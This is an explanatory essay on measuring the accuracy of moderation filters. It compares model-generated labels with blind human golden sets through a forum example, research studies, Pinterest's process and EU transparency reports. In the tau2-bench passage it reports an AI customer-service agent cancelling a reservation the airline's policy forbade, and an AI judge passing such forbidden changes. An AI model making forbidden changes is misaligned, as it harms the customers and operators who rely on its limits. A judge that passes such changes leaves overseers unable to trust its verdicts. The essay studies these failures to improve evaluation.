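Asking for variety may not fix this. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write texts for translation tests, with different topics, lengths and styles. Texts by the same model still resembled each other, even on unrelated topics, more than they resembled the other models' texts. But these texts were in Bemba and Aymara, and the researchers say the effect is minimal in languages that models handle well.

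A generator that writes the replies also tends to label them by what the prompt requested. If the prompt is "write a reply that talks down to a beginner", the reply is labelled a violation even if it is merely brisk. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) shows how often a model can fail to follow its instructions. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write reading-comprehension questions to detailed specifications. After several rounds of better prompts and automatic filtering, one of them judged 73% of the questions about negation and 89% of those about quantities to be valid, meaning that they were what the prompt had asked for.

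A model that labels real replies instead of writing them avoids that problem but still has to interpret the rule. "Talk down" might cover only insults and sarcasm, or any answer that leaves a beginner feeling foolish. The model's interpretation will shape all 1,000 labels, and the founder's will affect them only if the rule spells it out.

Human reviewers could catch the difference, but the generator can influence them too. A reviewer who sees the manual reply next to the label "violation" may only ask whether that label is reasonable. For a contested reply, both "violation" and "fine" are reasonable. In Song and colleagues' image test, reviewers who could see the labels agreed with the labels more often than people who couldn't see them, but the two groups were answering different questions. To measure how much seeing a label sways people, researchers would have to ask both groups the same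 question and show the label to only one.

### A test that picks the worse filter

Suppose the founder counts curt brush-offs as talking down, while the generator counts only insults and sarcasm. Both label the same 1,000 replies and they disagree on 100. The forum is choosing between two filters. Filter X follows the generator's reading and matches its labels 95% of the time. Filter Y follows the founder's reading and matches the founder's labels 92% of the time. (These numbers are invented too.)

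| | 900 replies with the same label from both | 100 replies with opposite labels | Score on the generator's labels | Score on the founder's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter X | Matches 855 | Matches the generator on 95, the founder on 5 | 95% | 86% |
| Filter Y | Matches 828 | Matches the generator on 8, the founder on 92 | 83.6% | 92% |

X scores more than 11 points higher than Y on the synthetic test, although Y is better for this forum by 6 points. Even a filter that matched the founder on every reply would score only 90% on the synthetic test, which is lower than X's score.

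A short formula gives the same scores. Let *a* be the rate at which a filter matches the reading it follows, and let *d* be the share of replies on which the founder and the generator disagree. Where they agree, a filter that matches one also matches the other, which happens on a(1 − d) of all replies. Where they disagree, the filter matches the other reading only when it departs from its usual one. Since there are just two labels, that happens on (1 − a)d of all replies. Adding the two gives:

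score against the other reading = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d

For X, this is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. For Y, whose usual reading is the founder's, it is 0.92 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.836.

The formula assumes that a filter matches its usual reading equally often on disputed and undisputed replies, but the disputed replies are probably harder. If all 50 of X's departures from the generator fell among the 100 disputed replies, X would match the founder on 950 replies, or 95%. If none did, it would match the founder on 850, or 85%. The 86% in the table is therefore near the bottom of the possible range.

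The founder also can't calculate how well a filter matches the founder's own labels from its synthetic score alone. Putting Y's 83.6% into the formula as *a* gives an estimate of 76.9%, but the true figure is 92%. The estimate is too low because 92 of Y's 164 disagreements with the generator are on the disputed replies, where disagreeing was correct.

Even without the independence assumption, a lead of more than 20 points on the synthetic test can't reverse under the other set of labels. The two sets differ on only 10% of the replies, so swapping them can't change any filter's score by more than 10 points. In general, a lead is safe if it is larger than twice the disagreement rate, so with 2% disagreement any lead above 4 points would be safe. This guarantee covers only the replies in the test. If the generator wrote few curt brush-offs, the founder will disagree with it more often on the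 live forum than on the test.

### Do models read the same rule differently?

Two studies each had several models apply one written standard and compared their verdicts. *Evaluating Epistemic Guardrails in AI Reading Assistants* (Agustin, 2026) examined a chatbot meant to help people read difficult texts without doing the interpreting for them. Agustin scored 120 of its responses with a rubric, then had Claude and Gemini score them with the same rubric. Claude was much stricter than Gemini, which rated the large majority compliant and none a violation, and often passed responses that Claude had marked down.

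The biggest gaps involved responses that politely declined to replace the reading but gave away much of the content. Agustin thinks Claude responded to whether the reader still had any interpreting to do, and Gemini to whether the response sounded like reading support. On the photographers' forum, a similar difference could decide the label for "Happy to help! Page 12 of the manual :)". The study is small, covers one chatbot and relies mainly on one person's coding, so it shows that such a difference can occur but not how common it is.

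A larger study, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), had three models check 5,000 chatbot responses against OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as violations or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%, and o3 35.5%. Agreement among the three models (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.42, similar to the agreement within some human panels that labelled toxic comments.

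Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences to interpretation rather than oversight. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. o3 found no violation because the curriculum contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet found one on the grounds that leaving out well-established theories broke the requirement to be factually accurate. In another case, about how banks assess loans, o3 was stricter because the response lacked a disclaimer about financial advice.

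No model in this study was consistently strict or lenient, so an operator couldn't make their readings match with a single adjustment. Moving a threshold might have worked if one model were always stricter than another.

Pairs of models disagreed on 23% to 32% of the responses, compared with 10% in the forum example. A filter that matched o3's labels perfectly would score under 68% on a test labelled by Claude 4 Sonnet. Ordinary forum replies would probably divide models less, because the researchers designed the requests to force a choice between competing values. These models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may agree more, but that would help the operator only if they agreed on the operator's reading of the policy.

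### A judge that repeats itself

Getting the same labels from a generator twice is only weak evidence that they are correct. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (November 2026), Im ran 2,160 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests for an airline or a shop and can change records in a database. The language model GPT-4.1 mini read each conversation twice and judged whether the agent had succeeded. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases, but matched the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the expected result, in only 56.2%.

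Nearly all of the mismatches were in the same direction. The model passed 92% of the conversations that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed. In one conversation that the benchmark failed, the agent cancelled a reservation that the airline's policy didn't allow it to cancel, but the conversation ended politely and the model passed it.

The judge hadn't seen the policy at that point, which could explain some of the mismatch, so Im repeated the test with the full policy in the prompt. On 120 conversations that two people had labelled, the judge's agreement with them about policy compliance barely changed. With or without the policy, the judge passed all 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The strongest model Im tried passed 6 of the 11 without the policy. With the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations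 that the people had judged correct.

The human labels for policy compliance were unreliable. The two annotators, Im and a colleague, had a kappa of only 0.31, even after meeting to align their criteria. Always answering "compliant" would have matched the final labels about as well as any of the automated methods did. The study is better evidence about forbidden database changes, which either happened or didn't. The judge gave nearly identical verdicts on those changes each time it was run, but the verdicts were almost always wrong.

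### Different models, same mistakes

If models erred independently, a second model would expose many of the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested for this independence using 71 models' answers to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers.

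Some of this overlap is harmless. Wrong answers aren't equally tempting, so two students would also match more than a third of the time. A few of the shared "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. But the overlap was greater for more accurate models. With accuracy held constant, two models from the same company matched only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies.

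In one task without a clear right answer, the same researchers had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They checked whether the models' ratings differed from human ratings in the same places. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. An odd human rating would shift every model's difference in the same direction, so the correlation doesn't prove that the models were wrong. It does show that the models resembled one another more than they resembled the people, which is a problem for an operator whose own reading is the standard.

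*SafePyramid* took its labels from a majority vote of three models. A vote helps if the voters make different mistakes. Suppose three generators each disagree with the founder on 10% of replies. If their disagreements are independent, the majority is wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of replies. If all three share the narrow reading of "talk down", the majority is still wrong on 10%, and the unanimous votes make the labels look more certain.

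In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but nobody could have known which one without the answer key.

### When the filter learned from the generator

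Many filters, including DynaGuard and CoPE, were trained on labels that a larger model produced. If an operator tests such a filter on labels from the same model or a closely related one, the filter may do well because it learned the larger model's labeling patterns.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in models that judge written answers. They trained copies of two small models on answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the three larger models judge contests between these "students". The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds that student's average win rate from the two judges, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gave its own student 61.8% of the wins and the other judge's student 38.2%, each student's average would be 50% and the score would be 11.8/50, or 23.6%.

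That was the score for GPT-4o and Gemini with the smaller student model. It fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that had produced the training data:

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage isn't inevitable, since the scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were close to zero. It was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming, which suggests that rules about tone may be more prone to it. The judges recognised their own students' answers at only about chance level, so they can't simply correct for the connection. In a separate test against human verdicts, instructions in the prompt did not reduce a judge's bias towards related models.

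A filter can inherit the generator's tendency to label certain replies a certain way. Li and colleagues didn't test this, but it seems likely to matter at least as much as a judge's taste in style. That taste can't favour a filter in the same way, because a filter outputs a label rather than prose.

### Valid items can make an easy test

Replacing the generator's labels with human ones doesn't correct any bias in which items were generated. Gill and colleagues compared their generated questions with the human-written datasets the questions were meant to imitate. Sixteen language researchers often preferred the generated material because it followed the guidelines more closely. The human writers had interpreted the guidelines slightly differently from one another and sometimes added their own touches.

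The tidier, generated questions were easier for most models. For this comparison, Gill and colleagues kept only valid questions and took the answers from people, so the generator's labels can't explain the difference. On the questions about quantities, all five models scored at least 16 points higher on the generated version, and their ranking was the same on both versions.

On the questions about negation, GPT-4o rose from last of the five models on the human version (69.8%) to first on the generated version (84.1%), while Llama 3.3 fell from first (81.0%) to third (81.4%). GPT-4 Turbo, the OpenAI model that wrote the generated questions, gained only 3 points on them, so a shared developer may not explain GPT-4o's rise. The published percentages also imply that the generated version had just 44 complete sets of passages, so chance could explain some of the change in ranking.

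The same thing could easily happen on the forum, though moderation is a different task from reading comprehension. A founder who checks whether each generated reply is a good example of talking down will approve the textbook cases. Real members write half-jokes, one-word answers and replies that are rude only to somebody who has read the thread. A filter could pass a test made of textbook cases and fail on these real replies, even though the founder had approved every label.

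### Adding more generators

The obvious defence is to use several generators, so that no single model's habits dominate. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an elaborate version of this on mathematics, language understanding and commonsense questions. The generators pooled their lists of topics, reworded one another's questions and looked at one another's answers before settling on a label. *Silencer* then combined the tests, giving more weight to generators whose results agreed with the combined result.

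Using several generators cut each model's advantage on its own test, measured relative to the average score of a group of reference models, from 0.113 to 0.009. It also raised the average correlation with rankings from human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833. An operator who suspects that a synthetic test favours one company's filter has good reason to use several generators.

The researchers removed most of the favouritism but hardly improved the labels. According to o3-mini, which served as the checker, 87.7% of the labels were correct before the generators compared answers and 89.2% afterwards, so about one in nine was still wrong.

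The weighting could do harm when the rule is subjective. If six generators limit "talk down" to insults and a seventh includes curt brush-offs, the seventh will look unreliable and get less weight, even though it is the only one that matches the founder's definition.

Cross-validation, in which models from different companies check the finished labels, has the same weakness. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) used it for 57,750 engineering questions and answers, and put an upper limit of 1.7% on the risk of invented content based on the agreement between models and the average of several judges. That check is sensible for engineering, where two models that calculate the same load are more likely to be right than two that don't. For the manual reply, agreement shows only that the models share an interpretation. *A Survey on Evaluating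 Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also warns that scoring or filtering data with language models adds those models' biases to it.

Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement here because it can expose vague phrases in the rule, as CoPE's comparison of two wordings can. But looking for disagreement will miss every reply on which the models agree with one another but not with the founder.

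### Simulated panels

A founder who can't recruit twelve beginners might ask a model to imagine them, which would at least produce a spread of opinions instead of a single label. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried something similar with four small open models on hate speech, offensive language and abuse of chatbots. The prompt told the model to consider the views of different groups. The model then gave one overall label, a list of individual annotators' labels, or the share of people who would choose each label.

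Asking the models for several perspectives helped them predict the overall label, but they struggled to reproduce the individual labels and the disagreements among them, which are the reason for having a panel. Adding examples to the prompt often didn't produce the full range of human judgments. The four models had seven or eight billion parameters each, and today's best models are far stronger and would probably do better. Real people's earlier labels would also help, as they did for Opt-ICL.

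In a simulated panel built without such data, all twelve votes come from the same model. If the model doesn't associate bare page numbers with condescension, none of its simulated beginners is likely to object to the manual reply. If the panel does split seven to five, the result looks exactly like one from a survey, but the founder can't tell whether any actual beginner holds either view. The founder can reasonably use simulated panels to find objections to consider, but not to produce labels for scoring a filter.

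### Do label errors hurt every filter equally?

If label errors were random, an operator could still use the test to choose between filters, because every filter takes the same test. Suppose the generator read the rule as the founder does but mislabelled a random 10% of replies. The formula gives Y a score of 83.6%, as before, but X would now get 0.86 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.10 = 78.8%. Both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from 6 points to 4.8, but Y still scores higher.

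The errors in the original example weren't random, because X made the same ones. To measure how much this matters, Yuan and colleagues gave seven models the same human-written questions twice, once with human labels and once with labels from the model being tested. They separately measured the effects of a model's choice of questions and its writing style. Most of a model's advantage on its own test came from repeating, as test-taker, the wrong answers it had given as labeller. These repeated errors accounted for 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, though the shares are rough because the three effects add up to more than the total advantage.

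Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key also distorts other models' scores. Models less accurate than the one that supplied the key got inflated scores, especially if they came from the same company. More accurate models lost points because the key marked their correct answers wrong wherever the key itself was mistaken. Filter Y scores lower than X for the same reason.

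Most of the evidence for these effects comes from questions with right answers. The two studies in which models interpreted a written standard compared judges, but didn't use the judges' labels to choose between filters. None of these experiments measured how often a generator's labels differ from those of the operator who wrote the policy, so the 10% in the forum example could be too high or too low. To measure this, researchers could have several operators and several generators independently label the same real posts under each operator's rule, then rank a few filters against each set of labels. An operator can do a small version of this for a single rule by labelling a sample of the replies before looking at the generator's labels.

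## How can an operator build a reference it can defend?

For the photographers, labelling replies before looking at any machine's labels takes three people and a few evenings. They need a golden set whose labels they can explain to a member who complains, and a score that predicts how the filter will behave on the forum. (All the forum's numbers in this section are invented.)

### Choosing the replies

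Suppose members posted 10,000 replies to beginners' questions in the last three months. A purely random sample would represent those replies but consist mostly of easy cases. An operator would learn more about the rule from a sample of borderline replies, but that sample would make violations look far more common than they are.

The founder can get the benefits of both by running the filter on all 10,000 replies and dividing them by score. Suppose 1,500 replies score high enough for the filter to flag them, 2,500 fall in a middle band, and 6,000 score low. The founder draws 100 at random from each band. Each sampled reply from the low band then represents 60 replies, and each one from the high band represents 15, so the founder can weight the results to match normal traffic.

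This is called stratified sampling. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) recommends it for estimating recall, because violations are usually so rare that finding enough of them in a simple random sample takes an enormous amount of labelling. If one reply in 100 broke the rule, the founder would have to read about 10,000 replies to find 100 violations.

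Other good sources of borderline replies are user reports, decisions that moderators reversed, and replies whose verdict changes when someone rewords the rule, as in CoPE's binocular labelling. These replies help to find gaps in the rule, but they should go in a separate set that doesn't count toward the score, because nobody knows how many replies on the forum each one represents.

### Labelling blind and sorting the disputes

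The founder and two moderators who have studied the policy each label all 300 replies, with the full thread in view. They don't see one another's labels, the filter's scores or any label from a language model. Comparing the moderators' labels with the founder's can reveal the founder's mistakes and whether the written rule leads other people to the same verdicts.

Suppose all three agree on 240 replies and split on 60, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.71. They should record this figure before they discuss anything, because discussion will raise it even if the rule is unclear.

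To find out why they disagreed, the three labelers each label the 60 disputed replies again a week later, mixed with some on which everyone agreed. If someone changes their label and the disagreement disappears, it was probably a slip, as in 26 of the disputes. The added replies keep the labelers from assuming that every reply is disputed, and may reveal slips that all three made on the same reply.

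For the other 34, each person points to the words in the policy that they relied on. Take "Nobody serious shoots with a plastic camera." One moderator passes it because the rule protects beginners, not their cameras. The other thinks that mocking the camera is a way of mocking the person who bought it. The policy doesn't mention equipment, so this is a gap that the founder can close. Twenty disputes turn out to be gaps. (If it's unclear where a gap lies, splitting the rule into yes/no questions can help.)

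That leaves 14 replies, including "It's on page 12 of the manual." Everyone has read the thread and understands the rule the same way, but they still interpret the reply differently.

The line between a gap and a lasting difference isn't sharp, since the founder could always add a clause about page numbers. A reasonable test is whether the clause would settle a whole class of replies without banning ones the founder wants to keep. The founder should speak last in these discussions, because moderators who hear the founder's opinion first may adopt it as their own.

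### Changing the rule and relabelling

If a kind of reply is likely to come up again, the founder amends the rule, for example by adding "Mocking a beginner's equipment counts as talking down." For an unusual reply that may never recur, it's enough to record a ruling with the date, the version of the rule and the reason. Moderators can apply a reason such as "Hidden because it ridicules the beginner for asking" to later cases that aren't identical, which they can't do with the label "violation" alone. The founder also adds the ruling to the policy that the filter receives.

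Each amendment can make earlier labels wrong, including unanimous ones. All three people may have passed "Cute, my nephew has that camera" because the old rule ignored equipment. The founder has to search all 300 replies for remarks about equipment and relabel them, or the golden set will mix labels made under two rules. It's worth keeping the old labels with the old version of the rule, so that last year's score still makes sense.

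The 14 unresolved replies go into a separate contested group. The forum still has to hide them or leave them up, but the filter's main score doesn't count either verdict as an error. The founder should decide which replies are contested before seeing the filter's verdicts, because afterward it's tempting to excuse the filter's mistakes by calling those replies contested.

The final score should come from new replies, because the founder has just written clauses for the old ones. Suppose the founder draws another 300 in the same way, and a moderator who missed the earlier discussions replaces one reviewer. If the three now agree more often, the written rule is a more likely cause than those discussions. Suppose they agree on 273 replies, for a kappa of 0.87. Of the other 27 disagreements, 12 are slips that they correct, and 15 remain contested.

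| Filter's score | Replies on the forum | Labelled | Violation | Fine | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 1,500 | 100 | 78 | 17 | 5 |
| Middle | 2,500 | 100 | 25 | 65 | 10 |
| Low | 6,000 | 100 | 2 | 98 | 0 |

Weighting these counts to represent the whole forum gives 78 × 15 + 25 × 25 + 2 × 60 = 1,915 clear violations. The filter caught 1,170 of them, so its recall is 61%. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 78/105, or 74%. The low band still makes the estimate uncertain, because the two violations found there represent 120. If the reviewers had found five there, the estimated recall would have been 56%.

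### Pinterest's golden set

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process at a company with much more content and many more policies. Pinterest's policy authors make the final decision on what a policy means. Specialists below them label the golden set and settle disputes about it. Ordinary reviewers and language models do most of the labelling, and the company scores them all against the specialists' labels.

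The specialists' time is expensive, so Pinterest uses a model to choose which images they review. The candidates come from user reports and from samples of what people see on the site. The model estimates how likely each image is to belong to the existing golden set, and the specialists get the least likely ones first. To check the result, Pinterest sorts its content into 256 visual groups and counts how many appear in the golden set. It also measures how much the golden set's mix of images differs from that of live traffic.

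This should stop the golden set from filling up with near-duplicates. But an unusual image can still be easy to judge, so searching for novelty may miss the borderline cases.

Pinterest measures its reviewers' agreement with one another (Cohen's kappa) separately from their agreement with the specialists' golden set. If reviewers agree with one another but not with the golden set, they probably share a misunderstanding, and the company can retrain them on that part of the policy. If they don't agree with one another, the policy may be ambiguous or their training may be poor.

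On adult content, a majority vote of three non-experts had a recall 4 percentage points higher than a single non-expert's, and slightly better precision. The best of the language models, GPT-5, caught 13.5 points more of the violations than the single non-expert, but also flagged 16.5 points more of the harmless images. Tian and colleagues conclude that the models were on a par with one non-expert. That seems generous. On informedness, which is recall minus the share of harmless items flagged, all eight combinations of model and prompt did worse than the non-expert, by between 3 and 35 points. (These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.)

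When a policy changes, the specialists relabel the existing golden set under the new guidelines. Comparing the old and new labels shows how many changed, before anyone retrains a reviewer or edits a prompt. Pinterest then scores every reviewer and model against only the new labels.

The company also retests its models when the policy hasn't changed. If a model with the same prompt starts scoring differently on an old version of the golden set, the cause must be technical. If its score drops only on the newest items, the content has probably changed. The photographers could copy the first check at almost no cost by rerunning the filter on the same 300 replies every month.

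Parts of the framework are hard to judge from outside. Pinterest publishes scores only relative to the single non-expert, whose accuracy it doesn't disclose, and gives no figure for how often the specialists disagreed. The golden set has one label per item, so it wouldn't show a lasting difference between specialists once they had settled on an answer. Pinterest's engineers also use the golden set to improve their prompts, and a prompt revised many times against the same items will score better on them than on new ones. This is why the photographers need their second batch.

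### Letting experts guide a generator

Some replies the founder worries about, such as sarcastic praise for a beginner's first photographs, may be too rare to appear in any sample. A language model can write examples, but without guidance it tends to produce textbook cases. In September 2026, Truong, Johnson and colleagues proposed in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* that people who know the setting fill in a template before the model writes any examples. The template specifies who the users are, what the test should measure, what every example must contain and what should vary between examples.

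They tried this with an organisation whose social workers observe classrooms in American schools and ask a chatbot to suggest questions for the teachers. They wanted to generate realistic requests to the chatbot. Six social workers corrected a draft of the template until they agreed on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the template and three sample requests to write 100 requests. For comparison, it wrote another 100 using three sample requests and a two-sentence description of the work instead of the template.

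Six social workers each read five requests from both sets, and five of the six preferred the set based on the template. The other set often dealt with isolated incidents, such as a teacher not helping a child open a snack. One social worker said they would look for a larger pattern before consulting a chatbot. The other set also never mentioned a child's "brainstate", an idea from the organisation's training that the social workers use all the time.

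The result is encouraging but less independent than it looks, because three of the six judges had also worked on the template. Requests based on the template covered more of the possible combinations of people, observations and interpretations than requests the model wrote without seeing it (a score of 0.23 against 0.16), though both sets missed most of them. But the list of combinations came from the template itself.

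In further tests, coverage depended mainly on stating what each example must contain and what should vary. Adding sample requests slightly reduced coverage, perhaps because the model stayed too close to them. So the photographers might do better to list what varies in real threads than to paste in their ten worst snubs. The list could include what the beginner asked, what they had already tried and whether the reply answers their question.

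The framework generates realistic replies but doesn't identify which ones break a rule. The founder and the reviewers would still have to label these replies blind. They should also report the generated replies separately from real ones, since each generated reply doesn't represent a known number of real replies.

### Correcting machine labels with a small human sample

By the next quarter the forum has 10,000 new replies, and nobody wants to label another 300. A language model could label all 10,000, and the operator could score the filter against those labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to correct such a score with a small number of human labels.

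Suppose the filter matches the model's labels on 94% of the 10,000 replies. The founder and the model then both label another 200 replies, drawn at random from the same quarter. On these, the filter matches the model 93% of the time and the founder 86% of the time. The model's labels therefore flatter the filter by 7 points, which the method subtracts:

estimate = machine score on the large set − (machine score on the sample − operator's score on the sample)

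= 94% − (93% − 86%) = 87%

The same sum can be written as 86% + (94% − 93%), so the machine labels add only one point to the founder's figure. They add it because the 200 replies appear to have been slightly harder for the filter than usual. The correction is calculated separately for each filter, so it can also restore the right order of two filters when a biased test has reversed them.

The margin of error, at 95% confidence, is:

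margin = 1.96 × √(s²/n + t²/N)

Here n is the number of replies with both kinds of label, 200, and N is the number with machine labels only, 10,000. The variance of the machine score is t², which is 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.056. The variance across replies of the difference between the founder's score and the model's is s². With yes/no labels, that difference is 1 or −1 when the founder and the model disagree and 0 when they agree, so s² is their disagreement rate minus the square of the 7-point gap. If they disagree on 10% of the sample, s² is 0.10 − 0.07² = 0.095, and the margin is 4.3 points.

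| Replies labelled by the founder | Founder's labels alone | With machine labels, 10% disagreement | With machine labels, 25% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±9.6 | ±8.6 | ±13.7 |
| 100 | ±6.8 | ±6.1 | ±9.7 |
| 200 | ±4.8 | ±4.3 | ±6.9 |
| 400 | ±3.4 | ±3.1 | ±4.9 |
| 800 | ±2.4 | ±2.2 | ±3.5 |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many human labels. Adding more machine labels hardly helps, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the small human-labeled sample. At 10% disagreement, the 10,000 machine labels help about as much as 50 more labels from the founder.

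In the last column, adding the machine labels makes the estimate less precise than using the founder's labels alone. In this example, that happens when the disagreement rate is above about 12%. The models that applied OpenAI's Model Spec disagreed with one another much more often than that, so machine labels could easily make the founder's estimate less precise for a rule about tone. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), gives the machine labels less weight when they are less useful, so the result is essentially never worse than using the human sample alone.

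The method works even if the model labels badly, but *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the model's labels must be independent of the data used for the correction. The founder can't use the same 200 replies both to improve the model's prompt and to correct its score. The sample also has to come from the same traffic as the large set. If the 10,000 replies were synthetic, the estimate would describe synthetic replies.

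Contested replies are hard to handle here because nobody knows which of the 10,000 are contested. The simplest solution is for the founder to rule provisionally on any that appear in the sample. The 87% then measures agreement with the founder, including on replies that other careful people would label differently.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated systems. It exempts micro and small enterprises unless they run a very large platform, so the photographers are probably exempt. In 2023, Wei and colleagues objected that the law didn't specify a measure or a ground truth, so platforms could choose whichever made them look best.

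The templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), in use since July 2025, have services report accuracy, precision and recall and describe how they calculated them. The templates don't specify whose labels define an error, so a service could use its policy team, contractors or another model, provided it describes the method. Reporting the accuracy of human reviewers is optional. The templates also apply all three measures to "automatically removed content", which makes little sense for recall, since recall depends on the violations that a system failed to remove.

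The first reports from the largest platforms cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the overall figures for eight of them. If a platform calculated all three from the same items, they also reveal what share of those items were violations:

share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall/precision)

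The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
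| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100% |

Comparing the platforms by accuracy would be pointless. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items and may be averages over several systems or countries. TikTok's would mean that nearly everything in its test was a violation, as if it had tested mainly on content that somebody had already flagged. A system that never flagged anything would have matched YouTube's accuracy of 98.9%. YouTube's tiny recall may reflect an odd definition of a missed violation as much as a bad system.

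Appeals can't substitute for labels because, as Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal, and some groups appeal more than others. Davy wants people to judge whether each decision followed the platform's own rules. An operator who adopts that standard still has to decide who interprets the rules and what to do when two readers disagree.

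Non-exempt services smaller than the largest platforms must publish their first full reports in this format by the end of February 2027. They can choose their own ground truth, so they should at least say what it is.

### A report for the forum

The photographers could publish this about their second batch of 300 replies:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Version 3, with its full text and the recorded rulings |
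| Replies | 300 of the 10,000 posted in one quarter, 100 from each score band, weighted back to normal traffic |
| Who made the labels | The founder and two moderators, working independently. No labels came from beginners or language models |
| Agreement before discussion | All three agreed on 273 of 300 replies (Fleiss' kappa 0.87) |
| Settled replies | 285, or about 97% of traffic |
| Filter on settled replies | Precision 82% (±8 points), recall 61% (±9 points) |
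| Contested replies | 15, or about 3% of traffic |
| Filter on contested replies | Flags about 23% of them, a rough figure because there are so few |

The founder can see from the recall that the filter misses about four in ten clear snubs. The row about who made the labels lets critics raise specific objections, such as the absence of beginners.

The founder can use the contested row to choose between filters that score the same on settled replies. A filter that flagged every contested reply would hide about 250 more replies each quarter than this one.
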